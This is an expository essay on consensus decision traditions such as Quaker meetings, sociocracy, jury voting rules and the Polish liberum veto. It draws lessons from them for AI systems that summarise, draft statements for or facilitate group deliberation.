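# Consensus deliberation traditions as models for AI-assisted collective decisions

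## What is being compared: ways of deciding together and the AI mediator

In consensus decision-making, a group discusses a question to reach a decision that all its members can accept, instead of adopting the majority's choice by vote. Quakers, members of a Christian movement formally called the Religious Society of Friends, run their business meetings this way. So does the Grand Council of the Haudenosaunee Confederacy, an alliance of Indigenous nations in north-eastern North America. Sociocracy, a system for running workplaces and communities, uses a variant in which a proposal passes unless somebody can give a reason against it. Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery from the public, use many of the same discussion methods, though many finish with a vote.

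All of these methods assign particular people to run the discussion. A Quaker clerk prepares the agenda, judges what conclusion the meeting has reached and writes it down. The Onondaga chiefs, called the firekeepers, open and close the Haudenosaunee council and confirm its decisions. Facilitators in sociocratic circles and citizens' assemblies bring in quiet members and summarize the discussion so far. All of these people follow rules and customs that groups have developed over a long time, often after something went wrong.

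AI systems now do parts of the same work. In Derry, Northern Ireland, an AI tool helps facilitators find common ground in a community dialogue, according to People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation*. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* draws on 50 such uses of AI in 22 countries, most of them pilots or one-off efforts. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) describes developers building tools that they say will lead small-group discussions or write consensus statements. The question is what the people who build and commission these systems can learn from human traditions of deciding together, including their failures.

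### The decision rules

Majority rule adopts the option that more than half of those voting support. Mendiguren's *Knowing and Navigating Decision Rules* describes a stricter and a looser alternative. A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority, often two thirds, while a plurality rule adopts the most popular option even if it gets less than half the votes. Unanimity requires every member to agree.

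Consensus here means a decision reached by discussion that all members accept, even if not all of them prefer it. Traditions differ on what counts as acceptance. Mendiguren requires only that nobody actively objects, whereas unanimity would require everybody to say yes. *Consensus Decision Making*, a Seeds for Change handbook for co-operatives and campaign groups, tells facilitators to look for active agreement, since a silent member may have a reservation that he or she did not feel able to voice. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, lets a chair declare "rough consensus" despite a standing objection once the chair has concluded that the group has answered it. The IETF's practice is a borderline case under the definition used here.

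A member of a consensus group who disagrees with a proposal can block it, which stops the decision, or stand aside, which registers disagreement, often on the record, without stopping it. Seeds for Change adds that someone who stands aside takes no part in carrying out the decision. In its handbook's example, a group of fifteen passes a proposal with no blocks, two members standing aside, one agreeing with reservations and twelve agreeing outright. The same group could reasonably have treated even one stand-aside as too many if unity had mattered more, for example over a policy that everyone had to be trusted to follow.

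In sociocracy, a proposal passes by consent, which means that no member has a reasoned objection to it. Sociocracy For All's *The Difference Between Whole-Group Consensus and Dynamic Governance/Sociocracy* ties objections to the group's stated aim, so a member who objects must show how the proposal would harm that aim, and disliking the proposal is not enough. Members must consent or object and cannot stand aside, on the theory that a hesitant member probably knows something the group should hear.

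Suppose a housing co-operative of fifteen people has a proposal to paint its basement. The basement example comes from Sociocracy For All, and it is simple enough to show how the decision rules differ.

| How the fifteen members stand | Majority rule | Unanimity | Consensus | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve agree, one agrees with reservations, two stand aside | Passes | Fails | Passes | Undecided: the two must consent or object |
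| Fourteen agree, one refuses out of dislike for the colour | Passes | Fails | Fails if that member blocks | Passes |
| Fourteen agree, one refuses because the paint would break the budget | Passes | Fails | Fails if that member blocks | Fails until the group changes the plan |
| Seven want it, eight would not have chosen it but do not mind | Fails if the eight vote no | Fails | Depends on how the facilitator puts the question | Passes |

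The last row shows that consent can pass a proposal that most members would have voted down, so it is not simply a stricter form of majority rule. Consent depends on what people can tolerate rather than what they would have picked. Sociocracy For All calls this the "range of tolerance" and gives the example of a vegetarian who would never cook Brussels sprouts at home, will eat them when a host serves them, and would object to meat. Under consensus, the result in that row depends on what members ask themselves. They may refuse if they ask whether the basement needs painting, but may agree if they ask whether they can say yes for the sake of the others.

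Sociocracy 3.0's *The Principle of Consent* compares decision rules by where each puts final authority. Majority voting gives it to the majority, or to whoever can persuade the majority. Consensus that aims at unanimity gives it to whoever blocks. Consent, on this account, gives it to reasoned argument. This is an advocate's description, and it omits that somebody has to decide whether an argument is good enough to count. Sociocracy 3.0 itself tells groups to test objections and act only on the ones that qualify. The member who hates the colour might say that residents will stop using the room. Somebody must then judge whether that objection reflects taste or harm to the co-operative's aim, and whoever does so holds much of the power that the rule was supposed to take away from individuals.

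When a group fails to agree, things usually stay as they are, so a block favours whoever likes the present arrangement. The World Trade Organization reversed this default for its dispute panels. A panel's report now takes effect unless the members agree by consensus to reject it, so a lone objector can no longer stop it.

### Seven steps in any collective decision

A decision rule covers only the moment of closing. Much of what shapes an outcome happens before that moment or after it, and a comparison of whole procedures needs a longer list:

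1. Who takes part?
2. Who sets the agenda, including the wording of the question?
3. How do people speak: in what order, for how long and to whom?
4. Who states what the group thinks?
5. How does the decision close?
6. How does the group record dissent?
7. Who carries the decision out?

Who takes part in a decision can determine its outcome before discussion begins. Seeds for Change holds that a consensus decision should involve everyone whom the outcome fundamentally affects, rather than everyone who turns up. Sociocracy gives small circles, typically of four to eight people, authority over a defined area. In Sociocracy For All's example, the cooks' circle of a residential community can raise the price of everybody's meals by ten cents, and the other residents can only give feedback.

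The agenda shapes a discussion in less obvious ways. Seeds for Change contrasts two ways of opening the same discussion at a protest camp. Asking "Shall we let the police onto the protest camp?" invites a yes or a no, but telling the meeting that the police want to come in and asking what to do leaves room for answers nobody has thought of yet. Rules for speaking also affect whose ideas come up. A go-round gives each person a turn, while open discussion tends to favor people who are quick and confident.

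At some point somebody has to put the group's view into words. In a small meeting, the facilitator may need only one sentence to say that people nearly agree on one part and need more time on another. With thousands of written comments, it becomes a large editorial job, and Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that every such summary determines what becomes visible and what disappears. This step is close to finalizing the decision, and groups often combine the two. Seeds for Change warns facilitators against remarking that everyone seems to agree and moving to the next item, since a confident minority can then push its idea through while the rest stay silent. Its handbook recommends stating the proposal in full, then asking for blocks and reservations before asking who supports it.

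Ways of deciding range from recording no dissent to recording fine degrees of it. The State of Connecticut's *Gradients of Agreement*, a chart for use in meetings, has eight positions from endorsement to veto. Two of these, between standing aside and blocking, are kinds of formal disagreement. One is for members who want their objection in writing but will support the decision, and the other is for members who also want no part in implementing it. A vote count of thirteen to two would not record these distinctions.

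It is simple to arrange for a decision to be carried out when the people who make it will also do the work. Citizens' assemblies and public consultations mostly hand their conclusions to a government, which may ignore them. In the OECD's 2023 survey of trust, fewer than one in three people expected their government to adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* reports agreement in the research literature that AI tools cannot close this gap between participation and policy.

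### What an AI mediator is, and its three jobs

The AI systems in question are built on large language models, which are computer programs that predict text. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of writing until it can calculate, for any passage, how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each next fragment of a word). The model writes by adding one word at a time and repeating the calculation on the longer passage. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, call the model at this stage a "next-word prediction machine". Developers then train it further, on worked examples and on people's ratings of its output, so that when asked to summarise forty comments it writes a summary instead of adding another comment.

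The model has no written rules for turning forty comments into one paragraph, so it can handle whatever people write. For the same reason, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, its output fits poorly with the democratic expectation that people can see how a result came about. Fluent text can also be wrong. *Ethics Training Agents*, a 2026 paper on an AI facilitator for group ethics classes, reports that when the system summarised a whole discussion at once, it left out ideas that participants had raised and added ideas that nobody had raised. The developers switched to summarising in batches at the end of each phase.

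An AI mediator is an AI system that facilitates a group's discussion or drafts statements of its common ground.

The most common use of AI here is to summarise views. The OECD classes this as "sense-making", which covers sorting large amounts of text into themes and identifying contributions that fit none of them. It counts sense-making among the most widespread uses of AI in public participation. A summary describes what people said, and nobody has to endorse it.

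Drafting common statements is a different task. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, an experimental Google DeepMind system that writes a group statement, a text meant to express what a group can jointly endorse. Tessler and colleagues define common ground as the propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, not necessarily as deep personal beliefs. A group statement may therefore express a shared view, or it may say where the group agrees and where it disagrees. Its weakness is that it can win general approval by leaving out whatever divides people, whereas an accurate summary can be unacceptable to everyone in the group.

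The remaining job is guiding live discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built a facilitator that follows a text chat and steps in when it calculates that a message would help. It sums up, prompts someone who has gone quiet, or argues for an alternative when agreement comes too fast. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) presents another facilitator, designed to counter weak justification and premature consensus among the participants, and overconfidence in the model itself. A good human facilitator does more than either. Chwalisz and colleagues mention watching emotions in the room, leaving space for silence, and giving time to someone who has burst into tears, which they describe as fairly frequent in citizens' deliberations.

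Of the seven steps, a mediator that guides live talk mainly affects how people speak, and one that summarises affects who states what the group thinks. A mediator that drafts has a wider effect, because members close their decision by accepting or rejecting its words. None of these jobs includes a formal power to decide. A Quaker clerk has no such power either, but most people who have sat through a difficult meeting would say the clerk's judgement matters.

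### What the comparison can and cannot establish

Settings this different can still share mechanisms. When one party in a meeting words the conclusion and everyone else must speak up to change it, that wording has an advantage because objecting takes effort and some nerve. This is true whether a chairperson or software supplies the wording. The result is steering, a shift in what a group decides that the facilitator or mediator causes, intentionally or not. Older traditions have had to deal with steering by people, and their remedies, such as an explicit test for objections, might also work with AI mediators, though experiments would have to show whether they do.

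A comparison also shows which steps an AI procedure leaves out. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never interacted directly; each wrote to the system and read its output. Tessler and colleagues see this as an advantage because people may be franker when no one is watching, but they acknowledge that trust and empathy may suffer. Chwalisz and colleagues doubt that the process counts as deliberation.

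The comparison cannot rank procedures by success rate, partly because groups choose their own. Seeds for Change lists a common goal, trust and sufficient time among the conditions for consensus, and advises groups far from meeting them that the method may not be right for them at present. The groups that persist with consensus are therefore likely to be the ones it suits. Quakers also bring a shared religious practice to their meetings, which no developer can reproduce in a panel of strangers. Chwalisz and colleagues say that even among citizens' assemblies, there is no ideal design that organisers could export from one context to another.

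Stakes differ, as does membership. The Habermas Machine experiments used groups of up to five people, and Tessler and colleagues leave open whether participants would still act in good faith if there were real political consequences.

There is also no agreed measure of success. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) notes that schools of human facilitation disagree about their basic purpose. Some aim to empower participants and foster mutual recognition, while others aim for a managed settlement of interests. Its review of recent live studies finds that AI facilitators rarely increase consensus, but that people like having them anyway. In a hiring exercise run by Córdova and colleagues, 56.5% of three-person groups settled on the right candidate with AI facilitation, against 32.6% without it. They could measure success this way because they had designed the exercise to have a right answer.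 A council deciding whether to go to war, or a Quaker meeting deciding whether to sell its building, has no predetermined answer to check its decision against.

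## Majority voting against unanimity: theory and experiments

There is a defence of majority rule that works even when nobody can say which decision is right. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

1. Decisiveness: every possible set of votes gives exactly one result, which may be a tie.
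2. Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote.
3. Neutrality: the rule treats both options alike, so if everybody switched sides, the result would switch too.
4. Positive responsiveness: if the options are tied, or x is ahead, and one person moves towards x, then x wins.

Hansen (2009), in a presentation with the same title as May's paper, counts a vote for x as 1, a vote for y as −1 and indifference as 0, which makes the proof short. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. If equal numbers favour x and y and everybody switches sides, the totals stay the same, so the result must too. But neutrality requires the result to switch, so it must be a tie. If one person then moves towards x, positive responsiveness makes x the winner, and x keeps winning as its lead grows.

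Unanimity fails the neutrality condition whenever the present arrangement stays in place until everyone agrees to change it. Favoring one option in this way can be deliberate. Since *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the United States Constitution has required a unanimous jury to convict but, as Povilonis (2026) points out, not to acquit. Treating the two verdicts differently makes sense if wrongful convictions are considered worse than wrongful acquittals. May's theorem is also limited in scope. Goodin and List (2004) stress in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* that it applies only to decisions between two options, and most interesting decisions start with more.

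### When many voters beat one

The other classic argument assumes that a right answer exists. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority of moderately reliable people can be much more reliable than any one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem applies to majority votes between two options and assumes that voters are competent and independent.

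If eleven voters are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least six are right, and so that the majority is right, is about 75%. With 101 such voters, it is about 98%. But if each of the eleven is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. If the original eleven had to be unanimous and voted without talking first, they would reach a decision about once in 270 attempts. Few groups can wait that long, though the decisions they reached would be right about 99% of the time.

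Spiekermann's *Jury theorems* separates the conclusion that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones from the conclusion that a huge group is practically infallible. Results of this kind are used to support both, but the second depends heavily on independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call "notoriously violated". Voters read the same newspapers and trust the same experts. If a forged document misleads most of its readers in one case out of five, the majority of a million voters who rely on it will still be wrong in that case. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still more reliable than small groups. Deliberation and how well informed people are both matter in their theorem, but neither plays a role in Condorcet's original.

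When voters are not independent, complete agreement can even be a bad sign. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, had a rule that a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* gives a modern rationale for this rule. It argues that if someone may have taken control of the panel, a unanimous vote looks much the same whether or not the judges are honest, while a lone dissent shows that at least one judge was free to disagree.

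### What a majority vote leaves out

A majority vote gives every person's preference equal weight, however strongly they hold it. If eight members of a fifteen-person housing co-operative slightly prefer a workshop in the basement, and the other seven strongly oppose it because they sleep directly above, the workshop is approved by eight votes to seven.

Under majority voting, the same people can also lose every time. The Ulster Unionist Party won every election to the Parliament of Northern Ireland from 1921 until Britain suspended that parliament in 1972, so the mostly Catholic nationalist minority never came close to governing. The 1998 peace agreement therefore requires support from both communities for certain decisions. Condorcet's theorem gives a permanent minority little reason to accept losing, because it treats losing voters as mistaken about a shared question, when they may have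 different interests.

With three or more options, majorities can contradict themselves. Here three members of the co-operative rank three uses for the basement:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Workshop | Laundry | Guest room |
| Member 2 | Laundry | Guest room | Workshop |
| Member 3 | Guest room | Workshop | Laundry |

When the three members vote on two options at a time, the workshop beats the laundry, the laundry beats the guest room, and the guest room beats the workshop, each by two votes to one. This pattern, in which every option loses to another, is called a preference cycle. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option will win. A chair who knows the members' preferences can therefore choose the outcome without breaking the rules.

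The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, so the problem is not limited to pairwise voting. It extends to AI mediators that combine rankings, as the Habermas Machine does when it picks among its drafts. Requiring unanimity avoids the cycle, but no change from one use to another has the support of all three members, so the basement stays as it is.

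### The price of agreement

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that the best voting rule requires the number of votes that minimizes the sum of two costs. External costs are what a person can expect to lose from decisions that others make against their wishes. They fall as more votes are required and reach zero at unanimity, since anyone can block a decision that would hurt them. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to assemble enough votes. They rise as more votes are required, and rise steeply near unanimity, because each of the last few holdouts can demand something in return for agreeing.

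That sum gives no special reason to set the threshold at half plus one. A co-operative might sensibly let eight of its fifteen members choose a paint colour, where being outvoted matters little, and require fourteen to sell the building. Buchanan and Tullock thought people could agree on such rules in advance, before they knew which side of each later vote they would be on. Hoffer and Niederjohn describe a large literature that grew out of Buchanan and Tullock's book, much of it on whether majority rule or unanimity is more efficient. Only one experiment before Hoffer and Niederjohn's had let groups choose their own rule, and it offered only majority rule and unanimity.

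External costs reach zero under unanimity only if doing nothing harms nobody. If a member who uses a wheelchair cannot enter the building without a ramp, that member is harmed every day the group fails to approve one, and under unanimity a single neighbour can keep blocking it.

### Could unanimity convict more innocent people?

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that requiring twelve votes for a conviction can put innocent defendants at greater risk if jurors think strategically, although most people assume it protects them. In their model, each juror has a private and imperfect impression of the evidence. A single vote to acquit is enough to free the defendant, so a juror's vote changes the outcome only when the other eleven have all voted guilty. A juror who leans towards innocence should therefore suppose that they have. Since eleven people have then apparently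 seen signs of guilt, the juror gives little weight to one doubtful impression and votes guilty too. But the other jurors can reason the same way, and if they do, their guilty votes are much weaker evidence of guilt than they seem.

For example, suppose that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, that each juror's impression is right 80% of the time, and that jurors want to be 90% sure of guilt before convicting. Let s be the chance that a juror with an impression of innocence votes guilty anyway. Each juror then votes guilty with probability 0.2 + 0.8s if the defendant is innocent and 0.8 + 0.2s if the defendant is guilty. A juror with an impression of innocence has no reason to prefer either vote if eleven guilty votes from the others would make that juror exactly 90% sure of guilt. This requires 0.2(0.8 + 0.2s)¹¹ to be nine times 0.8(0.2 + 0.8s)¹¹, which gives s ≈ 0.58.

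| Twelve jurors, no discussion | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, each follows own impression | Almost none | 7% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 0.7% | 35% |
| Seven of twelve, each follows own impression | 0.4% | 98% |

Strategic jurors do worse on both counts under unanimity than under a bare majority. With these numbers, following one's own impression is also the best strategy under the seven-vote rule. Adding jurors slowly raises the share of innocent defendants convicted towards 0.8% under unanimity, but lowers it towards zero under majority rule.

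In laboratory experiments that Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey published in 2000, many participants under unanimity voted to convict against their own private evidence, as the theory predicts. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which compared voting in sequence with voting all at once, gives the theory less support. Its participants learned from votes they could see, but when everyone voted at once, they did not reliably work out what it would mean for their own vote to be decisive, which the theory requires them to do.

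A more basic objection is that real jurors talk. Peter Coughlan showed in 2000 that if jurors share a standard of proof, they can hold a straw poll, reveal their impressions honestly and then all vote for whatever the pooled evidence supports. His argument is weaker when jurors want different things, since a juror determined to convict has a reason to misreport in the straw poll. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, tested groups with shared and with conflicting interests under simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. Without discussion, the rules produced clearly different outcomes, in the directions theory predicted. With discussion, the differences shrank and every rule gave more efficient results.

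Coughlan also pointed out that the original model treats any dissent as an acquittal. In most American courts, a divided jury leads to a mistrial instead, and prosecutors can try the case again. A doubtful juror who votes to acquit therefore doesn't permanently overrule the other eleven, and has less reason to defer to them. The paradox seems to hold for voting without discussion but to describe juries poorly.

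### Juries under different rules

If discussion narrows the differences in outcomes, the rule may still change the discussion. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington tested this for their book *Inside the Jury* (1983). They recruited volunteers from the jury pools of three Massachusetts counties, formed 69 twelve-person mock juries and showed all of them the same filmed re-enactment of a real murder trial. A man had stabbed another outside a bar after a quarrel and said it was self-defence. A third of the juries had to be unanimous, a third needed ten votes and a third needed eight. Saltzburg (1985), in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*, reproduces the results:

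| Votes needed | First-degree murder | Second-degree murder | Manslaughter | No verdict (hung jury) | Average deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve of twelve | 0 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 138 minutes |
| Ten of twelve | 5 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 103 minutes |
| Eight of twelve | 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 75 minutes |

No jury acquitted, and the most common verdict was the same under every rule. In juries that needed fewer votes, voting began earlier, deliberation ended sooner, and members of small factions spoke less. These juries were also somewhat more likely to organise the discussion around rival verdicts, while juries that had to be unanimous more often went through the evidence before turning to the verdict.

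Hastie and colleagues considered a first-degree murder verdict clearly excessive, and counted it in favour of unanimity that no unanimous jury reached one. Saltzburg is not persuaded, with good reason. By chance, 28% of the jurors assigned to the ten-vote rule had favoured first-degree murder from the start, against 21% under unanimity. Hastie and colleagues responded by comparing only juries that began with four to six jurors who favoured it. Four of the ten juries under the ten-vote rule convicted of first-degree murder, and none of the five under unanimity did. But if the rule made no difference, all four convictions would still fall in the larger group by chance about 15% of the time. Saltzburg also doubts that second-degree murder was the "correct" verdict. It may be common in real trials because unanimous juries have to compromise.

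Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005), in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, studied 50 real civil juries that the Arizona Supreme Court let them film. Each jury had eight members, six of whom had to agree. Thirty-three juries ended up unanimous anyway, one hung, and sixteen overruled at least one holdout. In one case, seven jurors who already had enough votes for a verdict kept trying to persuade the eighth, and applauded when she joined them. Other juries were less patient, and one foreperson opened by reminding everybody that "we don't have to sit here and argue with one person". Jurors mentioned the six-vote rule within the first ten minutes in six of the sixteen juries that ended with holdouts, but in only six of the thirty-three that became unanimous.

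Jurors on divided juries, including those on the winning side, rated the deliberation as less thorough and their colleagues as less open-minded. Diamond and colleagues found no evidence that the holdouts were eccentric. But the study had no comparison group of juries required to reach unanimity, and harder cases could produce both more dissent and worse ratings.

The usual argument against unanimity is that one stubborn juror can waste a trial. Diamond and colleagues estimate that a five-sixths rule would lower the rate of hung criminal juries from about 6.2% to 3.6%. The rate would not fall further because 58% of hung juries have at least three holdouts and would still hang. Louisiana made the opposite change, from requiring ten votes to requiring twelve. NCJA's *In Louisiana, Move to Unanimous Verdicts Hasn't Resulted in More Mistrials* reports a newspaper's count, which found hung juries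 in 4.6% of nearly 2,000 trials before the change and in 24 of 542 trials (4.4%) afterwards. The later sample is too small to rule out a modest increase, but the result suggests that many would-be holdouts, or the people arguing with them, adapt when a verdict requires every juror to agree.

### Who speaks

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, asked whether the decision rule affects people differently depending on who is outnumbered. They put 470 people into 94 groups of five, randomly assigned each group to unanimity or majority rule, and varied the number of women from none to five. Each group chose a principle for redistributing income, which was then applied to the money members earned by correcting spelling mistakes. Separate microphones recorded how long each person spoke, with 20% of the group's speaking time being an equal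 share.

| Women in the group | Unanimity: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Majority: average man | Majority: average woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 17.9% | 21.8% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 17.6% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 17.3% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 17.8% | 18.3% | 20.4% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman did 13% of the talking, while women in groups of four women and one man did slightly more than their share. Under unanimity, the average woman spoke for 17% or 18% of the time however many women there were, but a lone man spoke for nearly 29%, compared with 18% under majority rule. Tali Mendelberg says in Princeton University's *Women don't always find power in numbers* (2014) that the researchers had not expected this, and that outnumbered men were using the veto that unanimity gave everyone.

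Influence followed the same pattern as speech. After each discussion, members named the person who had influenced the group most. Where women were the majority, a woman came first or tied for first in 73% of groups under majority rule and 53% under unanimity. Where women were outnumbered, this happened in 13% of groups under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant add that outnumbered women faced more hostile than supportive interruptions under majority rule, while under unanimity supportive interruptions were more common.

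Each combination of rule and gender balance had only six to ten groups, all the participants were white and non-Hispanic, and the groups with three women under majority rule did not fit the prediction. Mendelberg reports the same basic pattern in school boards across the United States, but those boards' rules were not randomly assigned. *Strength in Numbers* (Karpowitz, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023) reports larger field experiments that followed 1,241 students in teams that worked together for months. These experiments twice confirmed that outnumbered women have disproportionately little influence, and showed that appointing a woman as leader largely corrected this. They did not vary the decision rule, so the evidence for the more surprising half of the 2012 result, that a veto helps outnumbered men at women's expense, still comes mostly from the original experiment.

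### The liberum veto

A veto protects anyone who is outnumbered, including people who do not need protecting. The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth had this problem in its parliament, the Sejm, which worked by unanimity. Under the *liberum veto*, any deputy could end a session by declaring that he did not allow it to continue. Because the Sejm treated a session's laws as a single package, one objection also cancelled everything the deputies had already agreed.

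For decades custom limited the use of this veto, and colleagues persuaded objectors to give way. In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński refused to let the session run past its time limit, probably on behalf of the magnate Janusz Radziwiłł, and the Sejm accepted his objection as valid. Other deputies later did the same. Of roughly 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, about a third passed no laws, and during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one passed any.

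Russia, Prussia and France all paid deputies to break up sessions. A foreign government that wanted to stop a tax or a larger army had to pay only one deputy. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty to preserve the Commonwealth's constitution, including the veto. Polish reformers abolished the veto in 1791, and Russia invaded the next year.

The Poles could avoid the veto by convening the Sejm as a "confederation", an emergency league of nobles that decided by majority. Reformers used this device when they could, and so did the Commonwealth's neighbours. In 1773 Russia, Prussia and Austria wanted the Sejm to ratify their seizure of about a third of the country. A single patriotic deputy could have vetoed this in an ordinary session, so they made sure that the Sejm met as a confederation. Bribing one deputy at a time had been enough to block change in Poland, but ratifying the treaty required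 a majority, which the three powers obtained with a shared bribery fund and troops in Warsaw.

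## Quaker meetings for business

A Quaker meeting, like the Polish Sejm, cannot outvote a member who objects. Yet Quakers have run their affairs without voting since the 1650s, and one stubborn member rarely halts a meeting. This is partly because the clerk judges both what the meeting has concluded and how much an objection should count. That discretion helps meetings get through their business, but it gives the clerk a good deal of power.

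### One item of business

On 12 November 1997, about twenty people met in the library of a Quaker meeting house in Scotland to deal with the month's business. One item was a request from Douglas Kline, a doctoral student in anthropology, to spend a year observing how they handled conflict. Kline (2002) describes the discussion in *Quakerly Conflict*, and Quakers in Britain's *General counsel on church affairs* sets out the rules for such discussions.

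The meeting began in silence. Quakers regard a business meeting as worship, even when they are discussing the accounts or the roof. The clerk then introduced Kline. A clerk should give enough background to start the discussion and say little about their own views. Kline stood, explained his plan and answered questions.

Other people then stood to speak. Some asked whether he would write down what people said during worship, and whether he would keep them anonymous. Somebody else thought the study could help the meeting. Speakers at a business meeting address everyone present, not each other, and pause after each contribution so that people can take it in. The rules discourage speakers from repeating themselves, and some meetings let each person speak only once on an item (Allen, 2022, *Exploring relations of power in Quakers' alternative forms of organizing*). These conditions make it hard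 to quarrel or to wear other people down by persistence.

When the clerk thinks the meeting is close to a conclusion, he or she drafts a minute while everyone waits, and reads it out. In the minute on Kline's study, the meeting gave him permission for a year, on condition that he took part unobtrusively, showed the meeting his draft chapters and kept all anecdotes anonymous. The meeting also told the clerk to send copies of the minute to Kline and the newsletter, and to announce the study that Sunday.

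A minute is only a draft until the meeting accepts it. Michael Sheeran, a Jesuit priest, observed Philadelphia Quakers from 1973 to 1975 and interviewed about 150 of them. His *Beyond Majority Rule* (1983) explains that each listener has to consider whether the minute reflects the discussion and whether he or she can accept it. A Quaker may therefore object to a minute he or she likes if it goes further than the group seems willing to go. The clerk then rewrites the minute or withdraws it. If the meeting still cannot unite, the clerk usually postpones the item to a later meeting.

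When the clerk writes the minute during the meeting, the people who heard the discussion can check the wording. Quakers in Britain discourage clerks from writing minutes afterwards for approval at the next meeting, when different people may be present. Once the meeting has accepted a minute, the clerk may correct the punctuation but not change the sense. In practice, Sheeran saw several meetings let the clerk write the minute later, including one that had just agreed on how to approach lapsed members before removing them from the membership list.

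### Seeking God's will

Quaker practice is a form of consensus as defined here, but many Quakers reject the word. They believe that God has a will for the group and that people who listen together, without fixed opinions, can recognise it. People seeking an ordinary consensus may start from what each person wants and look for something everybody can accept. Quakers are supposed to set their own wishes aside, so a compromise between two sides would miss the purpose of meeting. Quakers NZ's *The Quaker Handbook* adds that neither an individual nor a majority has authority.

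This belief changes what it means to accept a minute. Quakers in Britain say that members who unite with a minute are expressing confidence in "our tried and tested way" of seeking God's will, without necessarily all agreeing with the prevailing view. A member can therefore think a decision is mistaken and still accept that the meeting has reached it.

Sheeran's most dramatic example came from a former staff member of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker relief organisation. In 1948 the United Nations asked the committee to feed and house refugees in Gaza. Every board member who spoke said the work needed doing but was too big for them. The chairman called for silence, and after ten or fifteen minutes the board agreed that of course they had to do it. This account is one person's memory, recalled decades later, and it does not show what changed the board's mind.

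A more ordinary case concerned a full burial ground next to a Quaker school. Some families wanted to enlarge it, while other members wanted to protect the children's playground. The clerk let the matter rest for a month, and it took six months to settle. By then tempers had cooled, and the meeting agreed to a small enlargement for existing members and other arrangements for later burials. Members felt they had found the best plan and not a weak compromise, though an outsider might call it a good compromise made possible by waiting.

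It is unclear how much the method depends on religious belief. Sheeran found Philadelphia Quakers who meant different things by God, and some who had never experienced the "gathered" condition, in which a group feels guided together. He saw business meetings come near that depth only three or four times in a year. The mostly non-Quaker faculty of Swarthmore College also used the method successfully. But members of the American Friends Service Committee told Sheeran that the process suffered when people fought for their own projects' budgets, and that whoever pushed hardest often won. Groups can evidently use the procedure without sharing a theology, but their members seem to need some reason to put their own interests second.

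### How members disagree

A Quaker who disagrees with a minute has several options, which Sheeran arranges from mild to severe:

| What the member does | What usually follows |
|---|---|
| States a disagreement but does not stand in the way | The meeting goes ahead |
| Asks the clerk to record his or her opposition in the minute | The meeting goes ahead, but more hesitantly |
| Says that he or she cannot unite with the proposal | The clerk postpones the decision, and members talk to the objector before the next meeting |
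| Stays away | The meeting may go ahead, but people notice |

Most dissenters stand aside, which is the mildest form of dissent. They know that they could have stopped or delayed the decision, so they often feel some duty to make it work. In a guide for clerks, Gwynedd Meeting in Pennsylvania asks everyone, including those with reservations, to help a decision succeed. Seeds for Change, by contrast, does not require people who stand aside to help.

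Standing aside also gives people a way back into the group. At Philadelphia's Yearly Meeting in 1975, members of one local meeting objected to the regional budget because they feared it would force them to dismiss their only full-time employee. It was late, several hundred people were present, and most speakers favoured the budget. The clerk announced that the meeting had approved it and postponed the question of who would pay. Someone called out that a number of people plainly had not approved it. Weeks later, the objectors told Sheeran that they were content and had never really wanted to block the budget. But people still had strong opinions about it months afterwards, because the clerk had moved on before the objectors could withdraw their objection, which might have taken only a few moments of silence.

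Recorded opposition is less common, and can affect how people receive a decision. The board of Pendle Hill, a Quaker study centre near Philadelphia, decided not to approve of unmarried students and staff living together, but let the administration allow exceptions. One board member asked the clerk to record his dissent, and four others added their names. None of the five wanted to stop the decision. The decision drew less criticism than Sheeran would have expected, perhaps because the recorded dissent showed how uncertain the board had been.

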